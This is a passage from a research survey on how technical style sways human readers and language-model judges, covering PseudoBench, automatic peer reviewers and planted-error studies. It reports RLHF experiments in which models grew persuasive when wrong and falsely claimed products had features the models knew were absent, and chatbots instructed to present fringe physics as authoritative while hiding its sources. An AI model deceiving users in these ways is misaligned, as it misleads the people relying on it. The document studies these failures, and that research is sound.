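The effect could be stronger in a paper, which mixes its claims with its arguments. JUPE normally presents the answer and the explanation separately, and in that format explanations raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a 0 to 1 scale. Merging the two into one continuous response increased this to between 0.20 and 0.23. Asking for a broader review reduced the effect only modestly. When five judges had to consider visual evidence and explanation quality as well as correctness, a plain explanation lowered their rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8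 points under the usual instruction.

It is therefore reasonable to expect a coherent account of why a result holds to make some judges more willing to accept a scientific claim, even when the link is broken. Neither the size of the effect in JUPE nor its finding that discriminability survives carries over to scientific arguments, and the latter already failed to hold for trivia questions with DeepSeek's reasoning. Measuring either for scientific arguments would require verdicts on both sound and unsound arguments, because a judge that has become more lenient and a judge that no longer notices broken links will both accept more bad papers.

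## Why technical style is trusted, and when that trust fails

When readers cannot check an argument, its technical style can be good evidence that it is sound. This evidence is weaker the more often unsound arguments are written in the same style, and language models have made that style very easy to produce.

### The case for trusting style

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Experts write in a technical register more often than other people do, and their arguments are more often sound.
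2. Readers cannot check most of the arguments they meet.
3. A reader who cannot check an argument should give some weight to any feature that is more common in sound arguments than in unsound ones.
4. So a reader who cannot check an argument should give some weight to technical style.

Step 1 needs its claim about soundness because experts write bad arguments in the same register as good ones. There is some evidence for a link between style and quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the complexity of the writing in research manuscripts with peer assessments of their scientific merit. Among manuscripts written without a language model, more complex writing was associated with higher assessed merit. However, complexity is not quite the same as technical register, and the association still allows for many bad papers with complex writing.

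Step 2 is hard to deny. A farmer who reads about the seed coating cannot rerun the trial, and a physicist is hardly better placed to do so. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out that even scientists rely on reputation because they cannot test everything a claim depends on. Collins and colleagues also think that people often take fluent language as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs.

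Step 3 follows from the law of likelihood, but it doesn't establish how much weight a feature deserves. A feature that is only slightly more common in sound arguments than in unsound ones meets the condition in step 3, yet it justifies almost no change in belief.

Eriksson's readers may have been following a rule like this when a meaningless equation impressed them. Among the papers they ordinarily read, those with mathematical models may well have been better on average.

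### Checking the speaker and checking the content

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, give a more general account of how people decide what to believe. People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Sperber and colleagues claim that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which the paper calls epistemic vigilance, for managing this risk so that communication remains worthwhile.

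In Pradhan and Goley's summary, a listener can be vigilant about the speaker, by asking who is speaking, or about the content, by asking whether the message is internally consistent. For the seed coating, a listener would check the speaker by asking whether the company knows how to run a field trial and whether it has a reason to exaggerate, and would check the content by asking whether a measured difference of 0.1 tonnes can support a claim of 0.5.

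Technical style is part of a message's content, but it mostly provides evidence about the author. An author who mentions heteroskedasticity has probably studied some statistics, but this does not show that the author's figure follows from the data. A reader who relies on technical vocabulary to judge the content has checked only the author, even though she believes she has checked both.

The models in Pradhan and Goley's group chats behaved rather like this reader when they trusted an analyst with impossible figures.

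### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much style can be worth. Suppose that half of all arguments are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones have a technical style. The probability that a technical argument is sound is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

If 90 of 100 sound arguments and 30 of 100 unsound ones were technical, 75% of the technical arguments would be sound. The likelihood ratio is 3, so technical style is useful evidence of soundness but far from conclusive.

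Now suppose that the style spreads to 85% of unsound arguments. The pile then contains 90 technical arguments that are sound and 85 that are unsound, so the probability that a technical argument is sound falls to about 51%. The ratio is only 1.06. Sound arguments are written just as they were before, but technical style is now only weak evidence that an argument is sound.

A plain style is still some evidence that an argument is unsound. At first, 10 sound arguments and 70 unsound ones are plain, so a plain argument has a 12.5% chance of being sound. After the change, 10 sound arguments and 15 unsound ones are plain, so the chance is 40%. But only 25 of the 200 arguments are now plain, so readers can seldom use this clue, and using it means trusting sound arguments less when they happen to be written simply.

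When writing takes little effort, the number of unsound arguments may also increase. If it triples, there are 255 unsound technical arguments and 90 sound ones, and the probability that a technical argument is sound drops to 26%. A reader who still relied on the old figure of 75%, which was once correct, would be badly wrong.

### When the reader can inspect the data

The case for trusting style applies to readers who cannot check the argument. When the data are on the page and the reader can interpret them, style should have little influence. A measured difference of 0.1 tonnes counts 6 to 1 against the company's claim of 0.5, however well the company writes. Style could still be evidence of things the page does not show, such as whether the staff recorded the yields carefully.

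Most readers are less certain of their checks than this. Suppose a reader judges 90% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones correctly. When an argument fails her check, the odds that it is sound fall by a factor of 9. If she initially thought it 50% likely to be sound, she should now think it 10% likely. If technical style had already raised her estimate to 75%, it should fall to 25%. With a check that is right 99% of the time, she would end at 1% without the influence of style and 3% with it. A reader who doubts her own check can therefore reasonably let style soften her verdict, but style should make less difference the better her check is.

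This calculation assumes that style does not influence the check. The image experiments by Cai and colleagues suggest that this assumption often fails for language models. If a judge's check is already biased towards well-explained answers, and the judge then adds the explanation as further evidence, it counts the explanation twice.

### When anyone can write like an expert

In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts published between 2020 and 2024 and found that in 2024, vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The change appeared across disciplines and journal tiers, and it was larger among scholars working in non-native English contexts.

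A change in vocabulary does not mean that the research became worse. Some of those scholars had probably been doing sound work but getting less credit for it because of their English, so the old signal was unfair to them. Language models may have reduced this unfairness while also helping authors with weaker work.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence that the signal has failed. More complex writing went with higher assessed merit in most manuscripts, but with lower merit in those written with the help of a language model. Promotional language showed the same reversal. The likelihood ratio for model-assisted manuscripts is therefore below 1, so elaborate prose in them is a reason for suspicion. The researchers conclude that complex language from models often disguises weak contributions.

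They also expect editors and reviewers to fall back on the author's reputation and institution. That would replace one way of checking the author with another, and it would hurt unknown researchers who have good results.

### Research reports for impossible claims

In *PseudoBench* (2026), researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities tested how easily a language model can give an unsound claim the form of a scientific paper. They used 200 pseudoscientific claims from Wikipedia and a Chinese internet forum, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. They kept only claims that cannot be tested or that violate well-established principles. Each claim came with supposed evidence.

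Seven agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out long tasks, had to plan a study, run it and write a paper in support of each claim. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.7, while Codex, OpenClaw, Nanobot, EvoScientist, ResearchClaw and ARIS all used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 then graded each paper from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria, and the researchers converted the grades into three scores from 0 to 100:

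| Measure | Range across the seven agents |
|---|---|
| Quality (how far the report resembles a formal paper) | 80.4 to 90.0 |
| Alignment (how far it keeps to the original claim and evidence) | 67.2 to 84.8 |
| Persuasiveness (how well it makes the claim look scientific) | 62.0 to 81.2 |
| Outright refusals | 0 to 4% |
| Other reports that rejected or heavily weakened the claim | 1.5 to 13.4% |
| Average time per report | 3.5 to 14 minutes |

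The highest "resistance" given in the abstract, 27.4%, is easy to misread as a refusal rate. Resistance is 100 minus the average of the three scores. A polished report that refuted the claim might score 90 for quality and 0 on the other two, which would give it a resistance of only 70. The agent with 27.4% resistance refused 3% of the tasks and rejected or heavily weakened the claim in 13.4% of the rest.

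The instructions also pushed the agents towards agreement by asking for a paper in support of the claim. When the researchers gave Codex a neutral instruction instead, the share of reports that rejected or heavily weakened the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%, and persuasiveness fell from 74.2 to 19.7. The researchers describe the remaining 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, but this group includes every report that kept more than a minimal part of the claim, so some of them probably weakened it considerably.

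The quality score fell only slightly, from 90.0 to 89.1. Codex's reports looked about as much like papers when half of them rejected the claim as when nearly all of them supported it. The formal appearance of a Codex report is therefore almost no guide to whether its argument is sound.

Agents kept more of the original claim in physics, engineering and earth science (scores of 86 to 87) than in mathematics or mysticism (73 to 75). The researchers suggest this is because mathematical claims can be checked directly and mystical ones don't resemble science, while the other fields have formulas and models but no quick way to refute a claim. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the argument that style matters most where claims are hard to check.

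No lay readers took part, so *PseudoBench* does not show that anyone would believe the reports. A human annotator graded 100 of the Codex reports and agreed closely with GPT-5.4. But both applied a list of criteria, such as misusing scientific terms and packaging data to look like an experiment, and a report can meet all of them without convincing a reader.

### Chatbots supplied with fringe physics

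Collins and colleagues made ordinary chatbots give expert-sounding wrong answers without retraining them. They set up two versions of GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT, and uploaded to each ten papers from viXra, an online archive of work outside the scientific mainstream. One set of papers was about the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetism, and the other was about gravitational waves. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject.

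The researchers instructed the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They then asked five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten for correctness.

Unmodified ChatGPT averaged 7.9 across the 11 questions. The altered version averaged 1.4 on gravitational waves, and both physicists gave it 0 or 1 on four of the five questions about the constant. When asked whether the constant can be derived from the best way of packing objects together, it answered yes and described models of tightly packed spheres, but the expert answer is that there is no known connection. It also answered that the LIGO observatory had detected real signals, but that these were not ripples in spacetime.

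The physicists who marked the answers were also on the research team and had chosen the papers and questions, so the marks are not independent, though this probably matters little with gaps this large. The chatbots' compliance is also unsurprising, given their instructions. Still, the demonstration shows that one model can produce right and wrong answers in much the same fluent, detailed style, which would do little to help a user who did not know about the uploaded papers tell them apart.

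Collins and colleagues believe that non-specialists would be convinced, because the non-physicists on their own team could not have seen the difference without help. This is plausible, but the team's experience is not a test on lay readers.

### Where models might learn to trust style

Producing technical style is different from trusting it in someone else's argument. Language models could have learned to trust it at several points in their training, which starts with predicting the next word in a very large body of text and continues in further stages. Pradhan and Goley compared versions of OLMo 3 saved after different stages, using the group chats from their main experiment.

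In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the preference training used here, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it receives a reward when a program verifies that its answer is correct, which is possible for many mathematics problems. The table shows differences in the weight given to a lone analyst.

| After this stage | Fitting method with valid statistics, compared with a bare claim | Fitting method compared with an unfitting one | Valid statistics compared with impossible ones |
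|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference training | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning (version 3.0) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning (version 3.1) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 already gave great weight to an appropriate method and barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones, so neither preference training nor reinforcement learning can have started these tendencies. Pradhan and Goley's figures show that the model's ability to tell appropriate methods from inappropriate ones fell during preference training and then rose, although they describe it as improving steadily.

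**Published text.** Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn from published writing that certain method words tend to accompany good sources. They also argue that published statistics are almost always internally consistent, so a model rarely meets the errors that would teach it to check them. This would explain both habits and fits their early appearance, but it remains conjecture. They say they did not test whether the models learned the habit from patterns in text. The comparison also has no version of OLMo 3 from before supervised fine-tuning, so the example answers used in fine-tuning could also have taught it.

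**Preference training.** Developers often train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If technical style impresses raters, both models could learn to favour it. Parts of this explanation have been tested.

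Models trained to predict human preferences seem to overvalue style. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that its model's predictions correlate with stylistic features more strongly than human preferences do. Early in training, the model was right only 57% of the time when people had preferred the shorter of two answers. This reliance on style shrank with more data and larger models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models and language-model judges were miscalibrated on jargon more than half the time, and connects such biases to patterns in the training data.

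RLHF can also make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using question answering and programming. Training raised human approval of the answers but not their correctness. They then repeated the training but rewarded the model only when an answer was right or a program passed all its tests. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the explanations produced after this second training were generally unconvincing, and the human evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Because only the reward had changed, this is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the models to become persuasive when wrong.

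A later experiment suggests that a model can make claims that contradict the information it has. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for a customer who wanted a particular feature. When the assistant had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

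Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of the answers to estimate what the models believed. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's estimated belief in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An index near 1 means that the model's assertions have little to do with its beliefs. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score near 0, because lying also depends on beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The models had not become confused about the products so much as less inclined to report what they believed.

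The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Each became 27 to 58% more common in the shopping task, but only about 4 to 10% more common on two other sets of questions. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect on how well people chose products, but unverified claims and true but misleading statements led them to worse choices.

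These experiments on RLHF show that training for approval can change what a model writes, but they do not show whether it makes the model give more weight to the same style in other people's arguments. In the OLMo 3 comparison, which is relevant to this question, preference training slightly reduced the weight the model gave to a technical method. Other developers use different preference data, so this result may not hold for their models.

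In reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, a model earns its reward by reasoning correctly from the figures it is given. Pradhan and Goley argue that because these problems have valid premises, the model never has to check whether the figures are possible. This could explain why the last stage of training made OLMo 3 better at distinguishing suitable methods from unsuitable ones but barely better at noticing bad statistics. It cannot explain where this weakness came from, because OLMo 3 had it before that stage.

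Collins and colleagues describe an informal test in which language models failed to question a false premise. They asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole with a mass of 1,000 suns and a neutron star with a mass of 10 suns. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 suns, and LIGO could not have detected a system with such a heavy black hole. Only one or two models noticed the problem with the neutron star, and none noticed the one with the detector. Training on valid premises might cause this behaviour, but a model that simply tries to do what it is asked would behave the same way.

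Pradhan and Goley propose, but did not test, that models may need training on problems whose premises are sometimes false and must be checked. One could test this directly by training two copies of the same model, one with such problems and one without, and comparing how much weight each gives to an analyst who cites impossible statistics. The model trained on these problems would also have to keep giving weight to valid statistics.

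## Whether automatic reviewers notice conclusions that do not follow

An automatic reviewer has a harder job than the judges described so far, because it has to read a whole paper and notice, without being told where to look, that the results do not support the conclusions. Dycke and Gurevych tested this in August 2025 by adding flaws to the reasoning of published papers, and found no measurable effect on the reviews. The models they tested are now old, and the strongest models of 2026 catch many planted errors, including some faults of reasoning. But even these often fail to score a flawed study design lower than the sounder design it was made from.

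### Damaging the reasoning of 133 papers

Dycke and Gurevych started from papers accepted at four major conferences on artificial intelligence and language processing, assuming that the reasoning in accepted papers is mostly sound. GPT-4o-mini laid out each paper as a graph of method, results, conclusions and findings. It summarised the research goal, listed the paper's contributions, kept the empirical findings among them and ranked these by importance to the goal. It then listed the conclusions and results, cited the passages that stated them, and recorded which ones supported which. Removing five papers that had no empirical findings left 133.

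Three researchers in language processing compared 139 of the extracted elements with the papers and judged 77% of them accurate. Extraction mistakes matter less than they might seem to, because the graph was used only to choose where to introduce flaws, and the same researchers checked the edited papers separately.

GPT-4o-mini then broke a link near the paper's most important finding and rewrote the passages that stated it. Each paper could get three damaged copies, one for each kind of edit:

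| What no longer holds | How the edit works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusions support the finding | It turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition | A speech model that beat text-only and earlier speech models now "outperforms all existing models" |
| The results support the conclusion | It adds a result that nobody measured | A 5% gain in accuracy on maths problems is joined by "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
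| A result supports the conclusion drawn from it | It weakens or negates the result | ChatGPT's consistency score falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

This produced 391 damaged copies. Because any edit might change a review, the researchers also made 540 copies with four kinds of harmless edit. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes, or disturbed the layout by adding spaces and moving tables and captions to the end. The harmless edits changed somewhat more text on average than the damaging ones, so the amount of editing would not explain a larger change in the reviews of the damaged copies.

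### What counted as a reaction

Twelve automatic reviewers reviewed the originals and the copies. Nine used a single model (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 or one of two DeepSeek models) with either a general prompt or the conference's guidelines. The other three were the multi-model system TreeReviewer, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which had further training on reviews.

The researchers measured three things in each review: how many aspects of the paper's soundness it discussed, what share of its statements were positive, and its overall score. They then subtracted the original's value from the copy's for each measure. A reviewer that noticed the damage should discuss more aspects of soundness, make a smaller share of positive statements and give a lower score.

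They then tested whether damaging edits changed the reviews more than harmless ones did, using a linear mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that accounts for several copies coming from the same paper. They ran 36 tests, one for each of the twelve reviewers on each of three measures, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two had p-values below 0.05, about what chance alone would produce (1.8).

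To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculated the size of each one's reaction and averaged it over the three measures:

$$\text{reaction} = \frac{|\text{average change after damage} - \text{average change after harmless edits}|}{\text{standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits}}.$$

The highest value for a real reviewer was 0.13, for Reviewer2. GPT-4.1 scored 0.08, and the lowest value was 0.02. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so even a reviewer that did not notice the damage would score above zero. Chance alone would give about 0.05, according to a rough calculation from the number of copies that treats them as independent. The median of the twelve reviewers is also about 0.05.

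The researchers also simulated an ideal reviewer to check that their measures could detect a reaction. For each copy, it paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper. For damaged copies, it also added a comment on the damage and lowered the score by a random amount. Its reaction was 1.70, and it was highly significant on all three measures.

### How much the null result rules out

Automatic reviews vary a lot even when nothing important in the paper has changed. Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of original papers with reviews of harmlessly edited copies and measured what share of the statements made in either review appeared in both. The share was 27% for DeepReviewer and 57% for the most consistent reviewer, GPT-4o-mini with a general prompt.

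With this much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a weak reaction. By the same rough calculation as before, it would usually have detected an average reaction somewhat above 0.2 standard deviations. If a reviewer noticed one broken link in ten, and its review changed by a full standard deviation each time, the average reaction would be 0.1, and the experiment would probably have missed it. If the reviewer noticed one in three, the average would be about 0.33, and the experiment would probably have detected it. The null result is therefore good evidence against frequent, strong reactions, but the reviewers may still have noticed broken links occasionally.

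The ideal reviewer does not remove this doubt, because its reviews were paraphrases of one text and 96% of their statements overlapped. With so little variation, the denominator is small, which makes the reaction of 1.70 large. A real reviewer that caught every broken link, but whose reviews varied as much as the others', would score lower, though it isn't clear how much lower. The simulation does show that the measures respond to a comment on the damage when the rest of the review stays the same.

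The measures are also indirect, since they count comments about soundness without checking what the comments say. If a reviewer replaced a complaint about the experiments with one about the broken link, the measures might not change. Dycke and Gurevych defend this approach by arguing that a review cannot mention every problem, but that serious faults should make reviews more critical on average.

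The annotators looked at 92 edited copies and judged that 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. If the other 10% were harmless, the average reaction would shrink by about a tenth, which is far too little to hide a strong reaction. But the 90% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the annotators saw the edits highlighted next to the extracted reasoning. This made their task much easier than that of a reviewer who meets the same sentence halfway through a paper. They also often disagreed about whether an edit did any harm. On the 25 copies used to measure this, their agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

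The edits to results are the most doubtful, because whether a changed figure still supports the conclusion depends on what the paper concludes from it. In the seed trial, a measured difference of 0.45 instead of 0.5 would still favour the company's claim by about 11 to 1. Lowering ChatGPT's consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807 matters if the paper concludes that ChatGPT was the most consistent model and a rival scored 0.85. If the paper only concludes that ChatGPT is fairly consistent, the new figure supports that almost as well as the old one, and a reviewer who never saw the original has no reason to object.

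The invented 7% should be easier to catch, because a careful reader will look for the experiment behind it and not find one. The main comparison pools all three kinds of edit, which could have diluted a reaction to any one of them. The models may also not have seen some of the damage, because the researchers cut the ends off papers that were too long for a model to read reliably.

The models' age also limits the findings. The version of GPT-4o-mini used dates from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Reviewer2 ranked first even though its underlying model, a small version of Llama 2 from 2023, is the oldest and smallest of them. This is another sign that the ranking is mostly noise.

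### Planted errors and withdrawn papers

A more direct test is to check whether a model mentions a known error. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah put one deliberate error into each of 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems with Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Zhang and Abernethy used withdrawn preprints whose authors had commented on what was wrong. Dycke and Gurevych put GPT-4o-mini's success rate in that study at around 40%.

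*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

Dycke and Gurevych suggest that the higher rates come from errors that a model can catch by recalling facts. Their example is a mistake in the formula for softmax, a standard function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. A model that recalls the formula can spot the mistake without following the paper's argument. But to see that a conclusion does not follow, the model has to compare it with results that may be several pages away.

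Some later evidence fits this explanation. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference submissions and tested whether two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, would catch them. The submissions were written after both models were trained. When asked for an ordinary review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Pixtral caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a difference significant at p = 0.08, which a reader can spot just by knowing the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the paper's tables show it rising.

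The two models also gave nearly the same scores to good and bad papers. Given only the text, they gave clearly rejected, borderline and clearly accepted papers average scores that were all between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10. Human reviewers had given those groups averages of 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8.

Besides recall, the gap may be due to the different tasks the models were given. Zhang and Abernethy, like Son and colleagues, asked models to find errors, while Dycke and Gurevych asked for a review. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, ran four automatic reviewers on Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn papers. Three existing systems, all built on GPT models, identified the error that led to the withdrawal in 2 to 9% of cases. Their own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 16%, or 26% when similar complaints also counted. The low rates may be partly due to the subject, since most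 of these papers are about theoretical mathematics and physics and the systems were designed for machine learning. Still, a model that can find an error when asked to look for one may well leave it out of a review.

Teo and colleagues also planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers. They drew a graph of each paper so they could count the steps between the statement they changed and the nearest main claim. Each system wrote several reviews, and a contradiction counted as found if at least one review identified it. The Claude-based system caught more than 70% of the contradictions placed in main claims, about four times as many as the next best existing system. All the systems generally did worse as the changed statement got further from the main claims. Part of the Claude-based system's advantage came from Claude, since putting Claude into one of the older systems also improved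 that system considerably.

A contradiction is easier to find than most broken links between evidence and conclusion, because a reader only has to notice that two sentences disagree, not work out how strongly the data support either. The planted contradictions were also sometimes noticeable because they fit awkwardly into the text. People who read 50 of them thought that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences.

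### Matching claims with evidence

A reviewer has to find the right data before it can judge whether they support a claim. Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *Can AI Validate Science?* with a benchmark called CLAIM-BENCH. Doctoral students marked the claims in 100 artificial intelligence papers from 2024 and linked each claim to its evidence. Six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had to find the same passages.

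The researchers measured precision (the share of a model's selections that the students had also marked) and recall (the share of the students' passages that the model found). They combined the two into an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. With the best prompting method for each model, F1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.59 for claims and from 0.35 to 0.47 for evidence. The models often found evidence the students had marked but also selected passages the students had not. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, had a recall of 0.69 for evidence but a precision of 0.34.

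People don't agree perfectly on this task either. When a second group of annotators marked 30 of the papers again, F1 between annotators was 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence. The 2024 models therefore did much worse than people, but the gap was smaller than their raw scores suggest. CLAIM-BENCH also doesn't test the harder step of judging whether the evidence is good enough, so a model could score perfectly just by locating all of it.

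In *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025), experts in machine learning matched weaknesses that human reviewers had raised about conference submissions with the claims they disputed. Language models were fairly good at classifying the weaknesses, but they did worse than experts at identifying which claim a criticism disputed and at checking the claims themselves. An automatic reviewer with this problem may write a reasonable criticism that misses the faulty inference.

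### Newer models

In 2026, several groups tested much stronger models on planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all published after the models' training data ended. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations and "general issues". The last category comes closest to conclusions that do not follow, but it includes typos as well as methods that do not match the results, evidence that does not exist, and abstracts that contradict the rest of the paper.

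Each model received a one-sentence request for a referee report in one run and 978 lines of instructions on what to check in the other. The table shows the percentage of errors caught.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, general issues | Astrophysics, all errors | Machine learning, general issues | Machine learning, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 67 | 61 | 69 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 73 | 61 | 84 | 81 |
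| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 49 | 37 | 67 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 58 | 53 | 69 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 27 | 12 | 29 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 36 | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 found most of the errors even when the request did not mention errors. When it reviewed unaltered copies of the papers with the one-sentence prompt, a panel of models and automatic checks judged only about 9% of its objections clearly false, so it was not finding errors by objecting to everything.

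Recall of the literature explains some of these results. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors in machine learning but only 18% of those in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because models know the machine learning literature better and can recognise, say, a famous method credited to the wrong paper. But recall cannot explain why GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in both fields with the one-sentence prompt. Those errors included percentages that add up to more than 100 and numbers in the abstract that differ from those in the body. To find the mismatched numbers, a model has to compare parts of a paper it has never seen.

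OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews, is the same kind of system as Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer. It caught almost nothing, which suggests that training on reviews can teach a small model to write like a reviewer without teaching it to check a paper.

Results were similar for psychology papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, including errors in statistics, causal inference and generalisation. GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and the weakest system, a commercial tool, caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, so some were bound to land near a planted error by chance. Nobody checked how many of the comments were correct.

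Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. In all seven they missed, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. From one paper he removed the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. An omission like this can weaken the link between the evidence and the conclusion without making any sentence false. If researchers measure 20 outcomes and report only the one that worked, a positive result is quite likely even when the claim is false.

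None of these studies mainly tested whether the evidence fits the claim. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Tampered ML*. They reconstructed experiment designs from prominent machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one flaw that undermined what the experiment could show. In some copies, the measurement no longer matched the claim, or one method was tuned more than the other. The typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed only 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder of the two versions, once in each order.

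Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 43%. The researchers had removed the easiest pairs, which lowers these figures. They also estimate from human checks that about 14% of the pairs lack a clear and serious flaw, so even a perfect judge would probably score below 100%.

Reviewers rarely get a sound version to compare with, so the researchers also had models score each design alone from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), where guessing would give 50%. If the differences in score roughly follow a bell curve, the flaws lowered the average score by about half a standard deviation. The best real reviewer in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment reached 0.13 on a similar scale. Opus 5 therefore reacts to flawed reasoning, but relying on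 its scores to reject flawed designs would be unsafe.

The models' written reasoning shows how technical style can contribute to these mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it gave more detail, followed common practice or offered a plausible justification for the flaw. In one case, a model favoured a design that leaked information about the right answers because the design disclosed the leak. Models often named the relevant problem but gave it too little weight, much as Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious but still relied on him. The researchers do not report how common each pattern is, so the examples cannot show how many of the errors came from style.

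The 2025 result should therefore not be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026. However, none of the newer studies repeats the original comparison on full papers, and a model that finds a planted error may not reflect it in its final score. Model reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers, although the conclusions of such papers can still follow from the made-up results.

### Human reviewers given flawed papers

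People miss unsupported conclusions too. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. It reported a trial of propranolol for migraine and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the 203 people who returned a review, 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance.

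Schroter and colleagues (2008) obtained similar results from 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* Each reviewer received three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference.

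GPT-5.5 detected planted errors at about twice the rate of the human reviewers, but this is only a loose comparison. The human reviewers read reports of medical trials that each contained many major errors, and a reviewer who has found three good reasons to reject a paper may not list the rest. The models in the 2026 tests were given other kinds of errors, in papers from other fields.

The 68% figure is more useful for interpreting Dycke and Gurevych's null result. It means that about one in three of Baxt's reviewers noticed that the conclusions did not follow. If the automatic reviewers had noticed as often, and had changed their reviews by a full standard deviation each time, the change would probably have been statistically significant. The automatic reviewers of 2025 may therefore have done worse than human reviewers did in 1998. But Baxt's manuscript may have had a more obvious fault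 than a single altered sentence or figure, and Dycke and Gurevych did not ask human reviewers to review their altered papers.

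## How to test whether a reviewer uses the data

A reviewer can reach the right verdict on a paper without using its data, because it may already know whether the claim is true or the wording may reveal the answer. Testers can check for this by removing the data, replacing them with data that contradict the claim, rewording the text without changing the data, or varying the writing style together with the link between the data and the claim.

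### Removing the data
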